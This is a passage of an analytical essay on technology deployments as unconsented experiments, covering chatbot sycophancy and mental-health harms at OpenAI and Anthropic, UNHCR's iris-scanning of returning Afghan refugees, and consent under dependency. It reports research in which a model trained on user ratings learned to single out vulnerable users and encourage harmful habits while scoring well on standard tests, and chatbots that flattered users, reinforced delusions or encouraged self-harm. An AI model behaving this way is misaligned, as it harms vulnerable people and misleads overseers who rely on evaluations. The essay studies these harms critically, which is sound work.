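An A/B test mainly compares averages. If a new version badly harms one user in 1,000, and all of those users switch from approving to disapproving, the approval rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, which a slight gain in approval among everyone else more than offsets.

People at risk from a chatbot's replies may still approve of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find those that could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below average only where users had acted on the chatbot's words, or adopted its judgements, in ways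 they often came to regret. The ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, if harmful agreement had bothered users at the time, the ratings should have shown disapproval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested where training on such ratings could lead. They trained a small open model to win approval from simulated users who brought it their personal problems. Some users rewarded it for encouraging destructive habits, including drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the retrained models often scored no worse than before. The vulnerable users were easy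 to recognise because their background information hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real people give weaker clues, but they give many of them over weeks of conversation.

User ratings do not have to produce this result. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When they used its scores to choose among Claude's answers to 360 difficult prompts, the share of answers that took over the user's judgement hardly changed. A broader reward can limit the influence of user approval, and OpenAI thinks its main reward signal was doing this before April.

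Commercial pressure can push a company back toward models that validate their users. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to do so, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

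### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress and how much its latest GPT-5 update had improved the replies. The head counts below apply OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same figures for the first two groups.

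| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fall in undesired replies in live use | Test score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 50% to 97% |

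These numbers are estimates of how many people were in a position where a bad reply could do serious damage. They are not counts of people ChatGPT has harmed, since people have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without any chatbot. The groups also overlap, so adding their numbers would count some people more than once.

These estimates are shaky because the signs are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 healthy users in every 10,000 would produce the whole 0.07% without finding any true cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Detectors also miss real cases, because people often hint at suicide without naming it.

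OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, so the 27% score does not mean that GPT-5 had been failing nearly three-quarters of distressed users. The 65% fall comes from live use and is better evidence about ordinary conversations, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. If 10% of replies had been undesirable, 3.5% still were. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good reply. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones, although any two of these experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

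These figures also weaken the argument that OpenAI needed a huge audience to find the problem. By the 3/*p* rule, a sign that appears in 0.07% of weekly users should turn up at least once among about 4,300 of them, and a sign that appears in 0.15% should turn up among about 2,000. Bad replies are rarer than distressed users, but if one in ten distressed users received one, 43,000 people would have been enough. OpenAI failed to find the problem in the spring of 2025 mostly because it had not started looking.

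OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week and announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

### Who came to harm

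Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. The count is weak evidence of how common such harm is, because journalists hear about the most dramatic cases and many people in crisis use a chatbot that did not cause the crisis.

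Medical records provide evidence that does not depend on the press. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 patients, most often by strengthening delusions. The study could not prove that chatbots were the cause, and it missed every patient whose chatbot use was not in the records. The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks it found only a small fraction of the cases, and he considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

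*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of these cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about a tenth. When users spoke of violence against others, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers selected logs that showed delusions, so these rates do not represent chatbot conversations in general.

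Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring how common the problem is, though for Claude rather than ChatGPT. They found that of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state. People using the same release can face very different risks depending on what they use it for. Problems of at least moderate severity were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had some potential to mislead the user or take over their choices, compared with under 1% in software development.

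The research as a whole still offers little evidence about causes. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and reports that dependent use correlates with symptoms of mental illness, but the illness may be a cause of the dependence or a result of it.

Some of the people harmed were not the ones using ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* recounts a Wall Street Journal report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. It also mentions Raine's parents, who have sued OpenAI, and the mother of a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. One participant in the chat-log study told the chatbot that he would kill people at an AI company, which he believed had killed his artificial girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that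 he try to bring her back first.

Less drastic harm to other people is probably much more common. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the distorted beliefs that chatbots encouraged were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude told users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic" and drafted messages to relatives and former partners. Some users sent these messages and immediately regretted it, but the other people affected had no way to rate Claude's responses.

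### Who held which role

Sorting these people by the four roles shows how the two failures differed.

| Role | The April 2025 update | Failures with people in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | About 500 million weekly users, especially those inclined to believe the flattery, and the people around them | Users in crisis or prone to delusions, their families, and anyone they might turn against |
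| Learned | OpenAI, from the complaints and its own review | OpenAI and the clinicians it consulted; later, outside researchers using logs that harmed users had donated |
| Gained | Most users, who got a less flattering version within days; OpenAI, which kept their trust | Later users in distress, who got better replies; OpenAI, which had a safer product to sell |
| Decided | OpenAI, against the doubts of some of its testers | OpenAI, under growing pressure from families, journalists and state governments |

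Most people exposed to the April update also gained from its correction, but in the second column a much smaller share did. The people who died and the bereaved parents gained nothing from the corrections. Families and journalists did much of the work of exposing the failure, although they had no say in what OpenAI released.

### Whether the same people gained

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the second column is too negative. Most distressed users survived, many kept using ChatGPT, and the October improvements reached them first. They may also have benefited from the service throughout. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that between a quarter and a half of respondents, depending on the sample, use chatbots for their mental health. The Danish records also include patients who used a chatbot to understand their symptoms or feel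 less lonely. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. For someone who cannot get a therapist, an imperfect chatbot that is available at any hour may be much better than nothing.

Independent evidence suggests that the corrections at least partly worked. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turned the logs of 18 harmed users into a test. Each model was given the real conversation up to a certain message, and another model judged its next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief or claiming to be conscious, in about 50% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because it had already misbehaved in most of the conversations, but the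 gap is large.

The same test also shows that successive releases do not always bring improvement. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored about 32%, which was better than GPT-4o, though GPT-5.4 then improved on GPT-4o. Long conversations remain a weakness. When 350 more messages of the user's history were included, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The two results do not directly conflict, because OpenAI's published comparison concerned requests for self-harm instructions, while this test measured active discouragement. But people who talk to a chatbot for weeks are the ones who most need active discouragement.

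All of this evidence measures the models' responses, but the reply is about what happens to people. To support it, researchers would have to follow the same vulnerable users before and after a correction and compare them with similar people who had not yet received it. A gradual rollout already creates that comparison group. If 1 in 1,000 such users had a crisis each month and a correction halved the rate, two groups of about 24,000 people each would be enough to show a difference twice as large as the random variation. OpenAI's estimates suggest that many times that number of its users show signs of psychosis or mania every week.

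That study would show whether a correction helps, but not whether vulnerable people are better off with the chatbot than without it. For that, researchers would need a comparison group with no chatbot. They would have to track hospital admissions, suicide attempts, people's relationships and the effects on their families, because satisfaction ratings can rise while a delusion deepens. They would also need both OpenAI's records of conversations and hospitals' records of outcomes. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases with no reported damage.

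## When a deployment is an experiment on people

A university researcher who wanted to follow vulnerable ChatGPT users before and after a correction to the model would first need approval from an ethics board. OpenAI needed no such approval to release the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, although the update reached far more people than any study would. Rules on human research generally cover studies that aim to produce general knowledge. A company releasing a new version of its product or an aid agency adopting a new tool has a different aim, even if it learns a great deal from the results.

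*Do no harm* (Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald, 2017) uses the term "humanitarian experimentation" for aid agencies' use of untested methods on people in crisis, which the agencies usually describe as innovation. *Humanitarian Experimentation* (Jacobsen, Sandvik and McDonald, 2018) argues that an agency that calls its tool "innovative" avoids admitting that the tool is untested, and so sidesteps the laws that regulate human trials.

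### Managing a risk and adding one

Aid work is always uncertain, so the definition needs to separate experiments from ordinary work in dangerous places. Sandvik and colleagues do this by looking at where the risk comes from. If medical staff give a well-known vaccine in a war zone, the danger comes from the war and the staff are managing it. An agency that brings an untested tool into the same place adds a new risk, which the surrounding disorder makes worse.

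Strictly speaking, an experiment is a structured test of whether something works. These authors object that much of what they criticise has no such structure, so people in a crisis face the risks of an experiment without its usual controls. They attribute this partly to the feeling that "something must be done", which leads people to focus on the harm of waiting and overlook the harm a bad tool can do. They also blame the slogan "fail fast", which aid agencies borrowed from technology companies and which suits organisations that don't suffer the consequences of failure.

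A technology can harm people when it fails and when it succeeds. In Kenyan refugee camps, network faults in a biometric system delayed or cancelled food distributions. A system that works perfectly can also do harm, because it creates a searchable record of each refugee's body that a government may later want, as happened with the data of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Success also encourages expansion, since each good result can be used to justify the next roll-out.

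Their taxonomy covers harm to aid recipients and harm to the agencies themselves, under three headings:

- **Distribution of harm.** A system for handing out relief also determines who suffers when it goes wrong. Agencies may treat refugees as suitable for trials that nobody would accept elsewhere.
- **Scarce resources.** Money and attention spent on an ineffective tool are not available for anything else. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, aid organisations sought mobile phone records to trace the spread of the disease. The records show only roughly where a phone is, while Ebola spreads through contact with bodily fluids, so they could not show transmission. The authors consider the diverted effort a worse harm than the loss of privacy.
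- **Legal liability and damaged reputation.** These fall on the agency, although the UN's legal immunity makes lawsuits a weaker threat to UNHCR than to most organisations.

The three authors argue that an agency should have to show evidence of a tool's effect before using it. Taken literally, this would be circular, because there is no evidence about a new tool until someone uses it. A more generous reading is that agencies should start where a failure would do the least damage. The distinction between managing and adding risk is also harder to apply when a new tool replaces a flawed method. Staff who try to remember faces turn honest people away too, so a scanner may add one kind of mistake while removing another.

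### Product updates, formal research and the Facebook study

Experiments are usually distinguished from ordinary practice by their purpose. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979 and which still underlies American research ethics, defines practice as work meant to help the person being treated, and research as work meant to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. The report says that a procedure isn't research merely because it is new, but that radically new procedures should be formally studied early on.

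Facebook's emotion study is a borderline case. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. For one group it left out some posts containing positive words, and for another it left out some containing negative words. It then counted the emotional words the users wrote. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

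Nobody had asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. After a public outcry, the journal printed a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

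Facebook's engineers constantly adjust the news feed and compare the results, so what the users experienced that week was hardly unusual. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, calls the outrage an "A/B illusion" because people object when a company compares two versions, but not when it imposes one of them on everybody without checking which is better. She has a point, and Kramer also said that Facebook wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out, which is a sensible thing for such a company to find out. But her argument works best when the company would be willing to defend either version as a service to the user, and hiding a friend's good news is hard to defend that way.

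It seems better to judge whether a deployment is an experiment on people by its risk than by its purpose. In the sense that matters ethically, it is one when those in charge don't yet know how a change will affect people and the change could hurt them in ways the old arrangement did not. OpenAI's April 2025 update fits this definition, and so does an iris scanner that nobody has tried on refugees and that can refuse them food. A new button colour does not. If purpose were the test, Facebook's study would count because it aimed at publication, while the April update would not because it was ordinary product work. Yet the update was probably more dangerous. Facebook's study moved the average user's mood very little, although we can learn almost nothing from an average about the depressed users among the 689,003. Judging by purpose also means that a company that keeps its findings to itself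 faces less scrutiny than one that publishes them, even though its users run the same risk.

### The iris trial on the Afghan border

UNHCR began the trial on 30 September 2002 at its Takhtabaig repatriation centre in Pakistan. According to UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2002), a briefing from the next day, more than 3,800 people came to register and staff scanned over 1,500 of them. The scan was compulsory for everyone over 16 and came before the other checks. The aid package consisted of $5 to $30 for transport, wheat flour, and a kit of plastic sheeting, soap and hygiene items. Staff asked anyone the scanner caught to leave.

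UNHCR reported that the scanner caught two people on the first day, and further checks confirmed that both had already received aid that year. On the second day it rejected 13 of more than 500 people. One of them, a woman, admitted that she had been through eight times because her husband forced her and their five children to keep coming back. "How can they argue now," said Rifaat Tajik, a UNHCR employee, "the machine can't make a mistake." She welcomed the scanner because recognising faces had been very hard and had made her doubt her own judgement.

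UNHCR had hoped to scan up to 120,000 people in a month. The pilot registered about 15,000 between October and December and rejected about 200, according to *U.N. Afghan Aid Program Relies on Iris Scanning*, an Associated Press report in Government Technology. UNHCR judged the pilot very effective and expanded the programme in 2003. Its spokeswoman, Maki Shinohara, said "we have to be accountable to donors". She also said that people claimed twice out of desperation, because many were going home to destroyed villages. Samina, an 18-year-old waiting in line at Takhtabaig, disliked showing her face to strangers but told the reporter, "we have to go home and this is the only way."

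The 2003 programme initially scanned only people over 12. Staff then noticed that some of the children looked familiar, and suspected that adults were borrowing children to collect more packages. In mid-July the agency lowered the minimum age to six. UNHCR's *Afghan children face iris test with wide-eyed wonder* (2003) presents this as protection for the children, who would otherwise have to make the journey repeatedly. More than 100,000 children under 12 had passed through unscanned that year. Some of the younger children scanned under the new rule needed several attempts. A reporter for the news agency AFP, whose story ran in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, watched a boy in a converted freight container pull his eyelids apart so the operator could get a good picture.

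In September 2003, UNHCR's *Pakistan* said that refugees who wanted help to return "must pass through an iris check". Only very young children and people with physical impediments were exempt. UNHCR's *Afghanistan*, a briefing from August, referred to "wily Afghans" and said that 130,000 people had taken the test "without complaint". In *UNHCR imposing compulsory iris-scans on returning refugees over six years old*, Tony Bunyan, editor of the civil liberties group Statewatch, called the scheme "highly objectionable" and criticised the agency's language about desperate people as patronising. Statewatch also argued that an iris scan is personal data even without a name, and that UNHCR seemed to have no data protection rules for the database.

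By October 2003 the system had checked about 202,000 people and refused about 1,000. UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2003) called this the first field use of such technology "anywhere in the world". The United Arab Emirates and Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had both begun iris checks in 2001, the former at its borders, so the claim is true only if "field" means something like a refugee programme in rough country. UNHCR also said the technology had performed flawlessly despite the heat and dust. But its longer account of the same day quotes its representative in Pakistan, Hasim Utkan, admitting to "initial hesitation about how well it would work", which suggests that the agency didn't know the outcome in advance.

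### How many of the refusals were mistakes

A rough estimate is possible from the head counts, although UNHCR published none. The software compares each new refugee with everyone enrolled earlier. The second person faces one comparison, the third faces two and the last faces *N* − 1, which adds up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2. If *f* is the false match rate per comparison, the expected number of false alarms is therefore about

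*fN*²/2

When a system compares every person in a group with every other, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so errors accumulate faster than people expect. Daugman and Downing, in *Searching for doppelgängers*, compare this to the birthday problem. If a system makes a false match once in a thousand comparisons, a group of just 38 people is more likely than not to contain one.

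Checking 202,000 people takes about 20 billion comparisons. A false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and a rate of one in a billion would produce about 20. The scanners raised only about 1,000 alarms of any kind, so the rate can't have been one in a million.

*Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) compared 632,500 irises from the Emirates' border system with one another. At a threshold of about 0.30, it found one false match in every 8 to 18 million comparisons, a much higher rate than the one in 1.5 billion on Daugman's web page. The two scales may not be exactly equivalent, because the 2005 figures adjust for how much of each iris was visible. The head counts below are rough calculations from the 2005 rates. The last column is included because the same database eventually held more than four million images.

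| Threshold | False match rate Daugman observed | Pilot (15,000 people) | October 2003 (202,000 people) | Later database (4 million people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 1 in 18 million | 6 | 1,100 | over 400,000 |
| 0.287 | 1 in 96 million | 1 | 210 | 83,000 |
| 0.277 | 1 in 2.7 billion | fewer than 1 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.267 | 1 in 50 billion | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 160 |

The table also shows how little a small pilot can prove about a large system. From the pilot to October 2003, the number of people grew about 13-fold, but the number of comparisons grew 180-fold. Suppose staff had investigated all 200 alarms in the pilot and found every one correct. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of false matches could still have been as high as 1 in 37 million comparisons. At that rate, the system would have refused about 540 honest people by October 2003.

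Daugman would dispute this, because his software tightens the threshold automatically as the database grows. In *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, he says that the often-quoted rate of one in a million applies to a whole search, not to each comparison, and that multiplying it by the size of the database is a common error. If UNHCR's system worked as he describes, the expected number of false refusals among 202,000 people was about 0.2, and "flawlessly" may have been literally true. But Wasserman reports in *Digital Image Quality for Iris Recognition* that a testing firm using the algorithm of Iridian, UNHCR's supplier, found one false match per 28,902 transactions. At that rate there would have been about seven false refusals, though this depends on how many templates each transaction searched.

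Critics have made larger claims. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016), Jacobsen calculated that a 3% error rate would produce 60,000 false matches among two million refugees. At a flat 3%, the Afghan system would have wrongly refused about 6,000 of its first 202,000 people, but it refused only 1,000 in total. If the threshold stayed fixed, 60,000 false matches would still be possible, but only if about 600 of those 1,000 refusals were mistakes.

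It seems unlikely that most of the alarms were errors. With a fixed threshold, false matches become more frequent as a database grows, because each newcomer is compared with more people. The refusal rate instead fell, from about 1.3% in the pilot to about 0.5% in the first seven months of 2003. Fewer people may have tried to claim twice, but the fall would still be surprising if most alarms were errors. Most of the 1,000 had probably claimed before. The number who hadn't could be zero or a few hundred. UNHCR could have resolved much of this uncertainty by publishing its threshold.

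A more cautious threshold would have let through few additional repeat claimants. Wasserman's figures imply that a threshold strict enough to cut false matches tenfold would have increased the number of missed repeat claimants by only about a fifth. In the test, the scanner missed roughly 1 in 94 of them. If 1,000 people tried to claim twice, about 11 would get through at the original setting and about 13 at the stricter one.

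### Why a refugee could not contest a match

Storing the iris codes without names gave refugees real protection, since anyone who stole the database could not look somebody up in it. But as Statewatch pointed out, an organisation that held its own iris scans with names attached could compare the two sets and identify people. The agency therefore overstated this protection when it said that the codes could serve no purpose except detecting repeat claims.

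The missing names also made a wrongful refusal very hard to contest. IT World Canada described how the software, when it found a match, raised an alarm and returned the enrolment number of the earlier scan. A refugee who had never claimed before would need to show that this number belonged to somebody else, but the record had no name or photograph to identify that person. In *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* (Jacobsen and Steinacker, 2021), Jacobsen and Karl Steinacker, who once ran refugee registration at UNHCR, write that staff could not overturn the result either, and that people recognised the problem only fifteen years after the system began. They add that UNHCR never used the design again. Its current system links each image to a person, which lets staff check a disputed match but requires UNHCR to hold data that identifies refugees.

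The same gap stopped UNHCR from learning how often the system was wrong. If staff can't tell a false match from a true one, they can't count the false ones, and the system will always appear to make no errors. The other checks helped on the first day, when they confirmed both alarms, but the agency's later notices don't include the number of alarms confirmed.

UNHCR may have been able to protect refugees' privacy and still give them a fair hearing. Daugman and Downing note that the codes of a person's left and right eyes are statistically unrelated. The agency could therefore have stored nameless codes for both eyes, using one for the search and the other for appeals. Someone claiming twice would match on both eyes, but an honest refugee who matched a stranger on one eye would almost certainly not match the same stranger on the other. Even at the loosest threshold in the table, the chance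 of that second match is 1 in 18 million. An appeal would have required another few seconds at the camera and a rule that allowed staff to overrule the machine.

### Who ended up with the safer technology

Jacobsen's strongest claim, in *Making design safe for citizens* (Jacobsen, 2010), is that by going through an untried system, refugees in the Afghan programme "delivered 'safety'" to citizens of secure countries, who received the technology with its faults corrected. She places the programme in a long history of colonial powers testing technologies on people abroad before using them at home. Drone companies have been open about a similar plan. Sandvik and colleagues quote the founder of Zipline, which delivers blood in Rwanda, saying that success there would "rapidly increase the adoption of this kind of technology in the US".

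For iris scanning, the claim about improved accuracy is hard to support, because UNHCR could hardly correct false matches it had no way of detecting. Daugman's evidence on error rates came from the Emirates, where the database consisted of foreigners the government had expelled, barred or put on a watch-list. He used their irises to recommend a threshold for a proposed British identity card. Jacobsen's pattern therefore fits the Emirates better than the Afghan border, although comparing anonymous codes in Cambridge probably added little to the risks faced by the people in the database.

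Jacobsen's claim about reputation has better support. *On humanitarian refugee biometrics and new forms of intervention* (2017) argues that UNHCR's trials made the technology more acceptable as well as improving its performance. The University of Cambridge lists the Afghan programme among its examples of iris recognition in use, and says that it processed some 800,000 people "in lieu of any other forms of identification". UNHCR described the scanner as an addition to interviews and family photographs, so Cambridge's account seems to make the programme more impressive than it was. Jacobsen also overstates one detail when she says, in *Political Violence and Humanitarian Technology*, that UNHCR described the programme as experimental. The agency used that word only for a single centre in the Afghan city of Khost, although it called the whole 2002 exercise a test.

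UNHCR's defenders have good answers. The agency was helping people return on a scale nobody had handled before, and Jacobsen and Steinacker concede that no organisation then had a registration system for several million people. Repeat claims used up money that could have gone to other refugees. The alternative to the scanner was human judgement, which may well have been worse. Between March and September 2002, staff turned away more than 396,000 people based on interviews, photographs and their memory for faces. If they were wrong about 1% of those people, they wrongly refused nearly 4,000, about four times as many as the scanner refused, rightly or wrongly, in its first year.

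The financial case is weaker than UNHCR made it sound. Its August 2003 briefing was headlined "New technology solution brings big savings", but the older checks had already saved $8 million in travel money before the trial began, or about $20 for each person turned away. At that rate, 1,000 refusals saved about $20,000 in cash, plus food and household goods. Scanning 202,000 people at the $2 a head that UNHCR expected to pay in the pilot would have cost about $400,000. To recover that in travel money alone, the scanners would have had to stop or deter about 20,000 claims. They may have done so, since that is only 5% of the number turned away in 2002, but there is no record of claims that people were deterred from making.

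Refugees did benefit later. From 2012, Syrians in Jordan could draw cash assistance with an iris scan, and 630,000 had registered by January 2016. Chicago Policy Review reports quicker payments and no major problems up to then. In Biometric Update's *UN using IrisGuard iris recognition devices to aid Syrian refugees*, UNHCR's Andrew Harper said "Refugees don't have to come to us," because they could go to a bank when it suited them. By the end of 2023, UNHCR's global system held the fingerprints and iris scans of 15.7 million people. In *UNHCR and Biometrics*, Loiselle lists the advantages the agency sees in it, including proof of identity for people without papers. She adds that voluntary contributions make up 85% of UNHCR's budget, so donors' confidence matters to refugees as well.

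Jacobsen's picture of refugees making technology safe for richer people is incomplete, because other refugees were among the main beneficiaries. They were still different people from those who bore the risk, since a family that the scanner wrongly refused at Takhtabaig gained nothing from a cash machine in Amman ten years later.

### What research ethics would have required

The Belmont Report sets out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons requires voluntary, informed consent and extra protection for those less able to decide for themselves. Beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and to ensure that the likely benefit justifies any harm that remains. Justice forbids choosing participants because they are easy to reach or in no position to object.

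The iris trial fails on respect. Staff assured refugees that the camera was harmless, but none of UNHCR's notices mentions a warning that the machine could confuse two people, and refugees who refused the scan went home without help. The trial's record on beneficence is mixed, since stopping fraud was a real benefit but the agency provided no remedy for a foreseeable error. The trial does better on justice than its critics acknowledge. UNHCR scanned returning Afghans because they were the people claiming the money, not because they were convenient subjects for a vendor.

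The Belmont Report was written for medicine and psychology. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel addressed technology in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits, and he gives 16 conditions for introducing one responsibly. Eight of them show how the iris trial differed from a chatbot release such as the April 2025 update.

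| Van de Poel's condition | Iris trial, 2002–2003 | ChatGPT update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn | Partly met: only the border could show how cameras coped with heat and dust, but false matches could have been studied without refusing anyone | Not met for flattery: Anthropic had a test for it in 2022 |
| Someone monitors the risks | Weak: staff could not identify false matches | Weak: OpenAI watched approval and daily use, which hid the harm |
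| Exposure grows in deliberate steps | Largely met: one centre, then several; adults, then children | Partly met: a small A/B test, then everyone within two days |
| The operator can stop or adapt | Met in principle, but UNHCR named no result that would make it stop | Met: the rollback began within days |
| Subjects know about the experiment | Partly met: they knew about the scan but apparently not about its errors | Not met: OpenAI promised to explain known limitations only afterwards |
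| Subjects can withdraw | Only by giving up the aid | Users could leave; the people around them could not |
| Vulnerable people get extra protection | Mixed: women operators and some exemptions, but compulsory scans from the age of six | Not met: OpenAI was not yet looking for users in distress |
| Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | Not met: a wrongly refused refugee had no effective appeal | Partly met: OpenAI restored the old version but could not undo what users had already done |

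UNHCR expanded more gradually than OpenAI, going from one centre to several over a year, while OpenAI went from a small test group to all its users in two days. But OpenAI was better able to stop its deployment, and its users were far freer to leave.

An aid agency could fairly argue that a trial shouldn't have to meet all 16 conditions before it starts. More than 1.5 million people went home from Pakistan in 2002, and an agency that waited for a perfect system would have been paying false claims, or relying on tired staff to remember faces, in the meantime. But that argument doesn't excuse the failures that were easy to avoid. UNHCR could have published the threshold, warned people that matches can be wrong and scanned a second eye on appeal without delaying any convoys. OpenAI could have run a test for flattery that its rival had developed three years earlier.

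Better design, however, would not have given people the freedom to withdraw. Even with a perfect scanner, UNHCR would still have controlled the money and food they needed for the journey.

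## Consent from people who cannot afford to refuse

UNHCR's 2020 guide to deciding refugee claims sets a high standard for consent. People must understand the facts and the likely consequences, have a genuine choice, and be able to refuse or withdraw "without adverse consequences". Human Rights Watch quoted the guide in 2021 when it accused UNHCR of breaking its own rules in Bangladesh.

Consent under dependency is agreement that people give to someone who controls what they need, when refusing is, or seems, too risky. Dependency makes it hard to secure consent that is informed, voluntary and possible to withdraw. When an aid agency collects data from people who need ration cards, its staff have little reason to explain the risks if they know that nobody will walk away. The people applying listen for what they must do to get a card, and may not ask questions for fear of seeming difficult.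 Refusing seems likely to lose them their rations, whether or not it would. Withdrawing later is no easier, because they will need food next month too, and by then the agency may have shared a copy of their data that it can't get back.

### Threats, pressure and a lack of alternatives

Coercion is a threat to make someone worse off unless they agree, but people can also feel pressure that nobody intends. A refugee may well doubt an official who sincerely says a question is optional if the same official is about to issue the ration card. Some people also lack alternatives, like the Afghans at Takhtabaig, who had nowhere else to get their travel money.

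Threats, unintended pressure and a lack of alternatives need different remedies. Whoever is making a threat should stop. An agency can ease unintended pressure by handing over the card before it asks the optional question, or by sending someone else to ask it. Neither step helps a person with no alternatives, because changing how the agency asks does not give them another option.

A lack of alternatives need not invalidate people's consent when the benefit requires the thing they are agreeing to. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative to it, and surgeons rightly treat the patient's agreement as valid. The surgeon cannot provide the cure without the risk, but an aid agency can hand out rice without sending anyone's thumbprint to a foreign government. If the agency requires the thumbprint anyway, it is using people's need for food to obtain their data.

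### One registration with two purposes

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. The country's government denies them citizenship, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh after the military began attacking them in August 2017. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that the attacks were genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

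Within months of the exodus, Bangladesh and Myanmar had agreed on a procedure for returns. Bangladesh would check the refugees' details and send lists to Myanmar, which would decide who was eligible to return. Bangladesh had already registered the refugees and taken their biometrics, but an independent evaluation for UNHCR found that its records lacked the details about families and home villages that the lists would require. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and they began registering the refugees jointly in June. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and asked about each family, its place of origin and its relatives abroad.

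Every refugee over 12 received an identity document called a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. UNHCR persuaded Bangladesh to print on it a commitment that nobody would force the holder to return. But the interview for the card also produced data for the return lists. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that its officers asked refugees separately whether they agreed to share their data with organisations providing aid in Bangladesh and whether they agreed to share it with Myanmar so that it could assess their eligibility to return.

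UNHCR's public messages blurred the connection between the Smart Card and repatriation. In September 2018 one of its registration officers told listeners to a Rohingya radio programme that the card had no association with repatriation. The officer added that Bangladesh would give Myanmar limited information about people's identities and home villages, but did not mention photographs, thumbprints or eligibility checks. That November, refugees protested in the camps, partly because they feared that the data would help Bangladesh force them back. A UNHCR official then told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". The agency later complained that Reuters had left out the context. It said its staff had consistently explained that Bangladesh might share data to check eligibility for return, and that this was separate from any actual return.

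### What 24 refugees remembered

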